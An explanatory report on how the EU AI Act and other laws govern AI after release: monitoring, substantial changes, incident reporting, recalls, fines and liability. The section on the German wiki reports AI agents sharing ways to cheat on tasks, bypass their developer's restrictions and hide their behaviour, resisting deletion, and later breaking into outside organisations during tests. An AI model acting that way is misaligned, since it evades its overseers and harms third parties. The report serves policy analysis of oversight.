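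South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's law, it has separate duties for sensitive uses and for very large models. Hiring software can count as "high-impact" AI, so the firm with the CV sorter would have to check before release whether its tool qualifies. It could ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm. If the tool qualifies, the firm must have plans for managing risks, explaining results and protecting users, arrange human supervision, and keep records of what it did. The Act encourages the firm to get an outside certificate but doesn't require one for release.

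Developers of the largest models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the ministry. The government set the computing threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Providers of generative AI must also tell users in advance that a product uses it and label its output.

The ministry doesn't approve systems before release. It can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and a company that breaches the safety duties can be fined only if it ignores such an order. The government has also promised not to impose fines under the Act for at least the first year, until 22 January 2027.

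## What must happen when a released system changes or causes harm?

Suppose the hiring firm's disability test goes well and the firm releases its tool. Within a year, employers have used it on far more people than the firm could have tested it on, and failures too rare to show up in testing begin to appear. The job market also changes, applicants learn to write their CVs for the software, and both the firm and its model supplier issue updates. The test results in the technical file gradually stop describing the tool employers are using.

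The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, reassess them after certain changes, report serious incidents, and correct or withdraw any system that no longer complies.

### Monitoring a system in use

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check whether the system still meets the requirements. The provider must do this "actively and systematically", so waiting for complaints isn't enough. The provider must set out its methods in a post-market monitoring plan, which has to exist before release because it is part of the technical documentation.

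Deployers hold much of the data. For example, an employer knows whom its recruiters interviewed and hired, while the provider of the hiring system may see only the scores. Deployers must monitor the system according to its instructions and inform the provider where relevant. If they have reason to think that it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authority. But Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, so the provider's contracts should require deployers to share the data it needs, within the limits of data protection law.

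The firm uses the monitoring results to update its risk management file. If monitoring shows, for example, that recruiters skip the lower-ranked applications the firm adds to every shortlist, the firm has to revise its estimate of the risk and probably find another safeguard.

The original Act required the Commission to write a compulsory template for the monitoring plan. The European Union's 2026 amendment replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for hiring tools begin. According to the amendment's preamble, this lets providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. That flexibility is reasonable because a hiring tool and a lift controller need different data, but it also makes it easier for providers to write plans that never specify what results would make them act.

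### A monitoring rule for the hiring tool

A useful rule has a measure, an alarm level and a response, all chosen in advance. The hiring firm might use this one:

| Part of the rule | What the firm decides |
|---|---|
| Measure | How many of 400 qualified women the tool leaves off the shortlist, checked every quarter |
| Alarm level | 62 or more (15.5%) |
| Response | Switch off the ranking within a day; recruiters read every application until the firm has fixed the cause |

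Recruiters again decide who was qualified, this time from a random sample of applications and without seeing the tool's scores. If the miss rate is still 12%, as in the firm's last test, the firm should expect about 48 misses, and 62 or more would occur by chance in only about 2% of quarters. If the true rate rises to 18%, the first check has about a 90% chance of triggering the alarm.

If the share of qualified women the tool wrongly excludes rises only from 12% to 15%, the first check has about a 40% chance of triggering the alarm. A lower alarm level would catch more small changes but cause more false alarms. Harm can also occur between quarterly checks. If the tool screens 25,000 qualified women each quarter, a rise from 12% to 18% would wrongly exclude another 1,500 before the firm reacted.

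deVadoss found the same pattern in simulations of a monitor that checks every result as it arrives. When a system's failure rate jumped from 2% to 20%, the monitor always raised the alarm, after 55 tasks on average. When the rate rose to 8%, it raised the alarm in only 45% of runs, and took 490 tasks on average to do so.

Switching to a fallback after an alarm also has drawbacks. In the simulations with the larger jump, it cut the average number of failures from about 220 to 41, but it was worthwhile overall only if the burden of handling a task by the fallback was less than 19% of the harm done by one failure. deVadoss therefore warns against judging a system by its incident count alone, because the count falls whenever someone switches the system off. The hiring firm should also record how many applications recruiters had to read after the switch and how many qualified people they missed.

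### When does an update create a new system?

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change made after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The duty applies even if the provider has no new customers.

Correcting a spelling mistake in the hiring tool's menu is clearly not a substantial modification. Selling the tool to decide which employees to promote is one, because that is a new purpose. Replacing the language model inside the tool probably is too, because the firm obtained all its test results with the old model. The supplier may also substantially modify the product by changing the model without telling anyone, which is a good reason for the firm to insist on a fixed version in the contract.

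Ferrario gives a harder example. A hospital uses AI to sort emergency patients into high and low priority, and an outbreak of respiratory disease brings in more elderly patients than the software's developers had planned for. For about a month, the provider retrains the model overnight on new hospital data. It also adds measures against age bias and a feature that explains each decision. Meanwhile, the hospital's engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't directly oversee. Accuracy stays stable, but the explanations become useless to doctors. The provider insists that it is still the same system, but many doctors disagree.

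If each of 30 overnight updates raised a released system's error rate by 0.1 percentage points, none would look important, but together they would raise it by three points. The provider should therefore compare each version with the one it originally assessed, rather than with the previous night's.

Under the Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. In Ferrario's example, twelve healthcare institutions in the country have licences for the software. If each modified its own copy, as the hospital did, there could be twelve different systems, each with its own provider, and test results from one hospital might be weak evidence of how the software performs at another.

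Ferrario proposes that an AI system remains the same system if its function, its requirements for working properly, and how well it meets them stay the same. These requirements include fairness and clear explanations as well as accuracy. Under this test, the hospital's software has probably become a new system, unless the provider had planned the changes. The test covers what the doctors noticed, which the accuracy figure did not show. However, a strict reading would also count a system as new if it had improved.

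deVadoss suggests a simpler rule that treats any change to the model version, prompts, tools, memory or resource limits as a substantial modification. An inspector could check this with a digital fingerprint of the configuration. But a provider would then need a new assessment to correct one word in a prompt, so it might put off useful repairs. The Act's own test avoids this by looking at a change's effect on compliance, though that leaves providers and authorities more to argue about.

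### Approving changes in advance

Some systems continue to learn after release, and repeating the assessment every time they adapt would be impractical. Article 43(4) therefore exempts changes from reassessment if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them at the outset and described them in the technical documentation. The hiring firm could plan to retrain its tool every three months on the same kind of data, test each version on fresh CVs, and release it only if it met both of the original limits. A plan to "improve the model as needed" shouldn't qualify, because it doesn't specify the changes in advance.

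The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, based on a law Congress passed in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application to sell a device. According to the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For software that looks for strokes in brain scans, a plan might cover retraining on images from new scanners, but not adding tumour detection.

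The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan for future changes before the manufacturer can rely on it, and can reject a plan that is too vague. In the EU, a notified body would usually do the same for a medical device, but the provider of a hiring tool approves its own plan.

### The exemption for systems already on the market

A high-risk system that reached the EU market before its deadline is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly. For hiring tools, the deadline is 2 December 2027. According to the preamble to the EU's amendment, a provider that lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit before the deadline can keep supplying units of the same type and model without an assessment.

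The exemption gives companies legal certainty and avoids disruption. Without it, a bank might have to switch off working credit software on the day the duties began, even though the software hadn't changed. But it removes the duties after release as well as the assessment before it, so the provider of an exempt system doesn't have to monitor it or report serious incidents under the Act, though the bans in Article 5 still apply.

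This gives companies an incentive to release early and then leave the design alone. For example, the maker of a rival hiring tool that misses 18% of qualified women could sell one copy on 1 December 2027 and supply a thousand more employers over the following years. If it redesigns the tool to treat career breaks fairly, it may lose the exemption and have to meet every requirement. It can avoid this by leaving the fault in place, though it may still face claims under anti-discrimination law.

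The incentive will weaken over time for many products. Customers expect software to improve, and a tool that runs on another company's language model can't stay the same once the supplier retires that model. A small credit-scoring program that runs on a bank's own computers could stay exempt for much longer.

It is also unclear how much change ends the exemption. The preamble to the original Act treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment, and an exempt system has never had that assessment. The amendment's preamble adds to the doubt. It protects a system "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged", but then ends the protection only after a significant change. A cautious provider would keep a dated record of the system's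 design.

The exemption is temporary for some systems and models. The 2024 Act requires high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030, even if they haven't changed, and general-purpose models released before August 2025 to comply by 2 August 2027.

### Which incidents must providers report, and how fast?

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

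Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. The fixed deadlines for these models come from the Code of Practice, which binds only its signatories.

| Type of incident | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Models (Code of Practice) |
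|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

These are maximum periods. The provider of a high-risk system must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add the details later.

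Reports on high-risk systems normally go to the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident happened. Since the amendment, providers under the AI Office's direct supervision report to that office instead. Under the AI Act, makers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights, because they already report injuries and deaths under medical device law.

The hiring tool could cause a serious incident without injuring anyone if its rankings broke anti-discrimination law. But a rise in the share of qualified women it misses doesn't by itself prove illegal discrimination, and a court might take years to decide. The firm has 15 days, so the prudent choice is to send an early report that explains the doubt.

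### Correcting or withdrawing a faulty system

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to believe its high-risk system doesn't comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall takes the system away from those who already have it or makes it unusable. The provider must also tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

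If the hiring firm runs its tool on its own servers, it can disable the tool for every employer in minutes. If employers have installed copies, the firm depends on the employers to disable them. Either way, a recall doesn't help the applicants whom the tool has already wrongly excluded, and Article 20 doesn't require the firm to contact them.

The duty to act immediately can conflict with other duties. A repair that changes how the tool ranks people may be a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment before release. After a serious incident, Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hinder an investigation. The safest course is to disable the tool, preserve a copy of the faulty version, and notify the authorities before repairing and reassessing the tool.

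### The agents that took over a German wiki

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents turned DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone could edit, into a message board. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that the agents made more than 15,000 edits, exchanging ways to cheat on tasks, bypass OpenAI's restrictions and hide their behaviour. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents created backups.

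The public learned of this from outsiders. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the activity in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised behaviour by AI agents. Reuters published their findings on 4 September. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. OpenAI denied a separate claim that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

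OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. Nolan (2026) noted in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that OpenAI didn't say in its statement when it had found out. On 7 September, the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but wouldn't say when. According to TNW, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take.

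Without those two dates, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported on time. If it had learned of the activity on 10 August and a 15-day deadline applied, its report would have been due on 25 August, ten days before the Reuters article. But it isn't clear that any fixed deadline applied.

### Misbehaviour without measurable harm

Nobody has shown that the agents injured anyone, stole anything or did serious damage to property. The Code's deadlines depend on such consequences, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, pointed out that the deadlines don't cover this kind of event. The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches arguably applies, because the researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London considered this attempted hacking, but OpenAI disputed that.

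The Hugging Face break-in was a clearer case, since the agents breached another company's systems. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv said the law was not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to be reportable.

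This gap matters because harmless misbehaviour can be an early warning. The wiki agents shared ways around OpenAI's restrictions in May and June, and in July other OpenAI agents coordinated in a similar way before they attacked Hugging Face. If someone had noticed the wiki activity in time and reported it, OpenAI or a regulator might have looked for the same behaviour elsewhere.

A legislature could require companies to report specified model behaviour whether or not it causes harm. The main objection is that the AI Office would receive more reports than its small staff could read, because models misbehave in minor ways all the time during testing. A narrower duty could cover only agents that act without permission on systems outside the company. It would apply to the wiki incident but not to an agent that cheated on an exercise inside the laboratory.

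For now, companies decide what to disclose about such behaviour. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) described the company's new internal process for reporting safety issues. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that American transparency laws wouldn't cover these events either. He wants legislatures to expand those laws.

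### When the provider doesn't notice

Every fixed deadline starts when someone becomes aware of the incident, so a company that monitors its systems closely has to report sooner than one that barely monitors them. Article 72 partly corrects this for high-risk systems by making failure to monitor a breach. Signatories to the Code also promise to monitor their models after release. It is disputed how far any of these duties apply to models that a company never releases.

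TNW wrote that none of the monitoring in place had caught the agents on the wiki. That seems hard to reconcile with the report that OpenAI officials knew about them before the researchers published, but OpenAI hasn't explained how they found out. Even if OpenAI's own monitoring did eventually catch the agents, they had been posting for about two months. The site's moderator was deleting their pages in June, but the Act neither requires website owners to report such activity nor gives them an easy way to learn whose agents are responsible.

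The outside researchers were also unusually lucky. The wiki was public, the agents left thousands of messages there, and about half used names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". If the agents had used a private server, probably nobody outside the company would have found them.

*Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament responded by calling on the AI Office to use its new powers rather than let companies report on themselves. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about other incidents last summer, in which their models broke out of test environments and attacked outside organisations. Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission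 said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

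## Who can stop a release or withdraw a system, and can they do so for every provider?

The Commission is the EU's only supervisor of general-purpose models, and it will act in that role if it opens formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but a 2026 EU amendment moved supervision of some to the AI Office, mainly those of companies that also make the underlying model.

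| What needs supervision | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | The AI Office |
| Systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group | The AI Office, with exceptions |
| Systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine | The AI Office |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | The national authority for that product, unless the system is part of a very large platform |
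| High-risk systems that banks and insurers use in their financial services | Usually the national financial supervisor |
| Most other systems | The national market surveillance authority |

The exceptions in the second row include critical infrastructure, the courts, and systems that police forces or border authorities provide. The rule on financial firms comes from Article 74(6), as reproduced in the commentary *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act* (Pehlivan, Forg and Valcke, 2024). The rule covers a bank's credit scoring but not its hiring software.

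The invented hiring firm uses another company's language model, so a national authority supervises its tool. If the model's supplier sold a rival hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise that tool. National authorities supervise the employers that use either tool.

This division lets one office examine a chatbot together with the model inside it. But a national authority that suspects a breach by a system under the AI Office has to send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office can take up to four months to say whether it will act. If the Office refuses, the national authority probably can't take the case itself, because the Office's competence is exclusive.

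### From a complaint to a withdrawal

Suppose that in 2028 a disability organisation finds that the hiring tool marks down applicants who mention a hearing aid. It complains to the market surveillance authority, as can anyone who believes a company has broken the Act. Under *Article 79*, which the European Commission publishes in an annotated copy, the authority must evaluate a system once it has "sufficient reason" to consider that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. No applicant has to prove first that they lost out on a job because of the tool.

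The authority checks the tool against all the Act's requirements and brings in the national body that deals with discrimination. The Act sets no deadline for this evaluation, which could take months. If the authority finds a breach, it orders the firm to correct, withdraw or recall the tool and gives it at most 15 working days to do so. Unless the case is urgent, the firm gets at least ten working days to respond before the authority issues the order.

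If the authority issued its order on 4 September 2028, the firm would have until 25 September to comply. If the firm did nothing, the authority would have to restrict or ban the tool in its own country and notify the Commission and the other member states. If it did so on 26 September and nobody objected by 26 December, the measure would count as justified and the other countries would have to take similar steps. If another authority or the Commission objected by then, the Commission would have until 26 March 2029 to decide, under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 81*. Its decision would bind every member state, including the first, which would have to withdraw the measure if the Commission found it unjustified.

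For up to six months, employers in one country might therefore be unable to buy a tool that is still on sale in another EU country. The firm must correct the tool everywhere in the EU, but if it has ignored one authority, it may ignore this duty too. For banned practices, such as nudification apps, the three- and six-month periods are shortened to 30 and 60 days.

If a system's paperwork is missing, an authority can act without showing that the system is dangerous. The European Commission's *Article 83* lists formal faults, including a missing CE marking, declaration of conformity, registration or technical file. If the provider doesn't fix the fault in time, the authority must restrict the system or have it withdrawn.

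Under Article 82, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk*, an authority can also act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. If the hiring firm had done all the required tests but a new kind of CV caused the tool to reject deaf applicants, the authority could still order the firm to remove the risk.

An authority can use any of these powers before harm occurs, but seldom before release, because it usually learns about a system only once it is on sale. The main exception is a system that needs a notified body's certificate, since the body can keep it off the market by refusing one.

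The powers are also limited for now. Until December 2027, an authority that finds a biased hiring tool can't order its withdrawal for breaching the high-risk requirements.

### Requests, evaluations and recalls of models

The AI Office normally starts by asking the provider of a general-purpose model for information. The European Commission's *Article 91* allows the Commission to request the provider's documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The provider must answer, and faces a fine if the answer is wrong, incomplete or misleading.

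If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that the draft procedural rules extended this to model weights and the infrastructure that hosts them. In a case like the invented company's, whose model broke into 17 of 40 simulated hospital networks, experts with proper access could repeat the test with better tools and see whether the model reaches the company's 50% mark.

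The Commission can then ask the provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets it ask for measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model only has to meet the general condition that it be "necessary and appropriate". If a provider offers commitments during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

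A provider that refuses a "request" under Article 93 can face a fine. *Article 101* (European Commission) sets the maximum at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. The Commission can't switch off a model that runs on a company's own servers in another country, so a recall depends on the company's willingness to comply, or on its fear of fines and of losing European customers.

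In principle, the Commission could question the company before a new model's release, during the weeks or months of training that remain after the early notification. But strictly speaking, an unreleased model has no provider, so a company with no earlier model in the EU could argue that Article 93 doesn't yet apply to it.

### Inspections and daily penalties for systems

The amendment gave the AI Office stronger powers over the systems it supervises. Under Article 75a, it can enter a company's business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company resists, the national authority must help and can call in the police. The AI Office can also order a company to preserve data and explain how its system works.

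Before the AI Office decides that a company has broken the rules, it must send the company its preliminary findings and let it defend itself. The company can offer binding commitments at this stage too. Otherwise the Office can order the company to comply, fine it, and publish the decision. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Article 75c adds daily penalties for a company that keeps ignoring an order. The limit is awkwardly worded, but is most naturally read as 5% of average daily turnover. At that rate, the penalties would take 219 days (0.03 × 365 ÷ 0.05) to equal a fine of 3% of annual turnover. A very rich company might tolerate that for a while, but the total keeps rising, unlike a single fine.

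Article 101 has no daily penalties for models, so the AI Office's strongest powers apply to systems, which often carry the lightest duties. An ordinary chatbot, as a system, is subject to the bans and some transparency rules, but the duty to assess the risk of large cyberattacks applies to the model inside it. If a company neglects that duty, the AI Office has to use its weaker powers over models.

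### How large are the fines?

The first three rows below list the maximum fines for AI systems, according to Sorena's compliance guide *EU AI Act Enforcement*. The last row covers models.

| Breach | Fixed amount | Share of worldwide annual turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing or using a banned system | €35 million | 7% |
| Breaking most other duties for systems | €15 million | 3% |
| Giving authorities or notified bodies false or incomplete information | €7.5 million | 1% |
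| Breaking the duties for general-purpose models | €15 million | 3% |

Large companies face the higher of the two limits, but for systems, small and medium-sized companies face the lower one. The amendment extended the lower limit to somewhat larger firms, known as small mid-caps, except for banned practices.

A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million for failing to assess a high-risk system. The hiring firm, with a turnover of €4 million, could pay at most €120,000. The lower maximum keeps a mistake from ruining a small firm, but it also limits the fine for small firms that cause serious harm on purpose. A nudification app that earns €200,000 a year would face a maximum of €14,000 under the AI Act, which its owner might treat as a business expense. Removal from the market and any criminal penalty matter far more for such an app than the fine.

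National authorities impose most fines over AI systems. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a city that builds its own benefits software might face no fine in one country and a large one in another.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia in August, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The questions covered safety, security and how the companies trained their models. They also covered copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign providers in the EU, reports that companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions on Article 55.

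The Commission's public statements became firmer in September after the reports about OpenAI's agents. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission has not recalled a model so far.

OpenAI and Anthropic had by then given the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that the Office had judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests about the summer's break-ins. One concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the other an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

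In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Any formal investigation would have to address the Act's exemption for research and testing. Lawyers told the press in October that the exemption puts these incidents outside the Act because both happened during tests. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg, which Stanciuc cites, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

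The Commission's argument is weaker for OpenAI's unreleased research model than for a model already on the EU market. If the Commission loses that point in court, the two most serious known incidents of the year will have fallen outside its powers, and only the legislature could extend those powers.

### Are there enough people to enforce the rules?

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports these figures from a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief. The safety unit has little more than one specialist for each company that received the August requests, and the same specialists also have to read Model Reports and follow up on incidents.

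Outside experts can help the AI Office, which has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers. These may help more than a few extra staff would, since an employee who reports a hidden test result can save inspectors months of searching. But the AI Office still depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three campaign groups and researchers including Stuart Russell ask the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about, for example, computing power and test results. That seems the right priority, because a fine for false information deters providers only if somebody can discover that the information was false.

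National capacity is harder to judge. The members of the European Parliament who complained in late November named three countries without a proper framework to enforce the nudification ban. The other 24 may not be ready either, because a country can designate an authority but give it very few inspectors. Companies may notice which authorities are weak, but basing themselves in those countries wouldn't fully protect them, because an authority in any country where a system is on sale can start the withdrawal procedure.

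### Foreign providers and their representatives

A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it supplies a high-risk system there. The same applies to general-purpose models, except open-source ones without systemic risk. The representative keeps the required documents, answers the authorities, and must give up the role if the provider breaks the rules. Authorities therefore have a contact in the EU, but the representative can't repair the system or turn it off, and the AI Office's inspectors can't search offices outside the EU.

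The rule on representatives doesn't cover other systems, including banned ones, so the anonymous foreign maker of a nudification app has no duty to name anyone in the EU and would be unlikely to obey one if it existed. Authorities can use general product law instead. If a serious risk remains and nothing else works, they can order a website to remove a product and, if it refuses, order internet companies to restrict access to the site. People can get around a block with a virtual private network, but most casual users won't. An app also loses much of its business if app stores remove it and its payment service drops it.

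Large foreign companies are easier to influence than small ones because they have European customers, offices and bank accounts. The Act's reach therefore depends more on how much a company would lose by leaving the EU than on where it is based.

### When the fault lies in someone else's model

If the authority traces the hearing-aid problem to the language model the hiring firm bought from its supplier, the withdrawal order still goes to the hiring firm, because it is the provider of the high-risk system. The firm could replace the model, which might require a new assessment, or persuade the supplier to fix it.

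The supplier has some reason to help, because it risks a fine if it doesn't make the required written agreement with the firm. Since July 2026, firms that build on another company's model have also been able to complain about a model's provider through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). If the national authority can't get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it, and the Office must pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days.

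These rules still leave the smaller company with most of the immediate cost, because its tool is off the market while two regulators and a much larger supplier discuss the cause. A careful firm would therefore try to negotiate compensation for defects with its supplier.

An employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank applicants, and so becomes a provider, depends on the chatbot's maker in the same way. The amended Article 25 requires the maker to provide documents and access and to disclose known limitations and failure modes. This duty does not apply if the maker has ruled out high-risk use, but that would be hard to claim if it had advertised the chatbot for "any task".

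Free models make the chain harder to manage. The amendment exempts publishers of free and open-source tools from the duty to make a written agreement, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The hiring firm and the publisher of a free general-purpose model are therefore supposed to have a contract, but thousands of firms may have downloaded the model without contacting anyone, and a small publisher couldn't negotiate with them all.

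### Models that people have already downloaded

An authority can order a company to take a downloadable model off its website, but it can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. In August 2024, the company Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face. Other users had already copied the model and soon made it available again. Nobody had ordered Runway to remove it, but an official recall would have faced the same problem.

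The authority could instead ask hosting sites to remove copies of the model, act against companies that offer it as a service, and order the withdrawal of high-risk systems that contain it. This could cut off most businesses and casual users, but it wouldn't stop a criminal who keeps a copy on a private computer.

It is also hard to hold someone responsible for making a downloaded model dangerous. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 4 × 10^24 operations. Removing a model's trained refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so whoever does it would not normally become the provider.

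The release of an open-weight model is close to final, so the best time for an authority to intervene is before the weights are public. Without a right to approve the release, the AI Office can only try to persuade the company to wait, by asking questions early and warning it about possible fines.

### Faster stops under privacy law

Privacy regulators have stopped AI services much faster than the AI Act's procedures would. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data because, among other faults, it had no legal basis for training on personal data and no age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of data for training, and an age check.

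The same authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data on 30 January 2025, two days after asking what data the company collected. DeepSeek had replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that EU law didn't apply to it.

Both orders took effect immediately because EU data protection law lets an authority restrict processing while it investigates. The ChatGPT case also shows that such an order can work against a company that wants to keep its customers. But the regulator could act only on privacy grounds. If ChatGPT had handled personal data lawfully but given users instructions for making a pathogen, the regulator would have had no basis for the order. A privacy order also does little about a model that runs on a user's own computer and sends no data to its developer.

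Other laws have filled gaps in the same way. The EU applied its platform rules to Grok, and the United States applied export controls to Anthropic's models. Governments can evidently stop a service quickly when an existing law covers it, but whether one does has little to do with how dangerous the service is.

### Pressure through the courts

Courts can act when regulators cannot or will not. Consumer organisations in the EU can ask a court to stop a company from breaking the AI Act in ways that harm consumers' collective interests. The amendment made this possible from 27 July 2026. Such cases could matter most in countries without a working authority, though they are expensive and usually slow.

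In the United States, much of the enforcement that the AI Act assigns to regulators happens through lawsuits. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, which the state calls a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit concerns agents in an internal test, so its success doesn't depend on whether OpenAI had released them, which is an advantage over a law that applies only from release.

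Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, after Florida sued in June. They allege that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). OpenAI calls its protections for young users "industry-leading". None of these suits has produced a judgment yet. If the states win, the rulings could force OpenAI to change a product already in use and could make other companies more careful, but they would come years after the release.

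The EU is also about to make it easier for injured people to claim compensation. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products released after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused their injury, but not that the maker was careless. If they show that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court must presume that it was defective, though the maker can try to disprove this.

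Suppose a gas boiler with an AI controller develops a fault and fills a house with carbon monoxide in 2029. If the family can show that the controller's maker skipped risk tests required by the AI Act, the court would presume that the controller was defective. The family would still have to show that the defect caused the poisoning, though the court can presume this too if the injury is typical of such a defect. The maker could therefore have to pay compensation even if no authority had ever asked for its file.

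When the maker is foreign, the directive also lets a victim sue the importer or the maker's representative in the EU. It excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. But a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects, so it has a reason to test a free model before relying on it.

The directive does little for people whom the hiring tool wrongly rejects. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or lost wages alone. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate law to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. A rejected applicant therefore has to find out that software drew up the shortlist, then sue under national anti-discrimination law.

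## Have checks before release kept faulty products off the market, and at what cost?

No high-risk AI system has yet had to pass the AI Act's assessment, so evidence on whether such checks work has to come from other schemes. In the United States, the FDA has cleared more than a thousand medical devices that use AI. Europe has relied on private certifiers for medical devices since the 1990s, New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, and AI developers have promised governments that they will test their models and publish the results.

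These records show which faulty products reached the market, but seldom those that a check stopped. For example, the invented hiring firm's first version failed its test, and nobody outside the firm would have heard of the failure.

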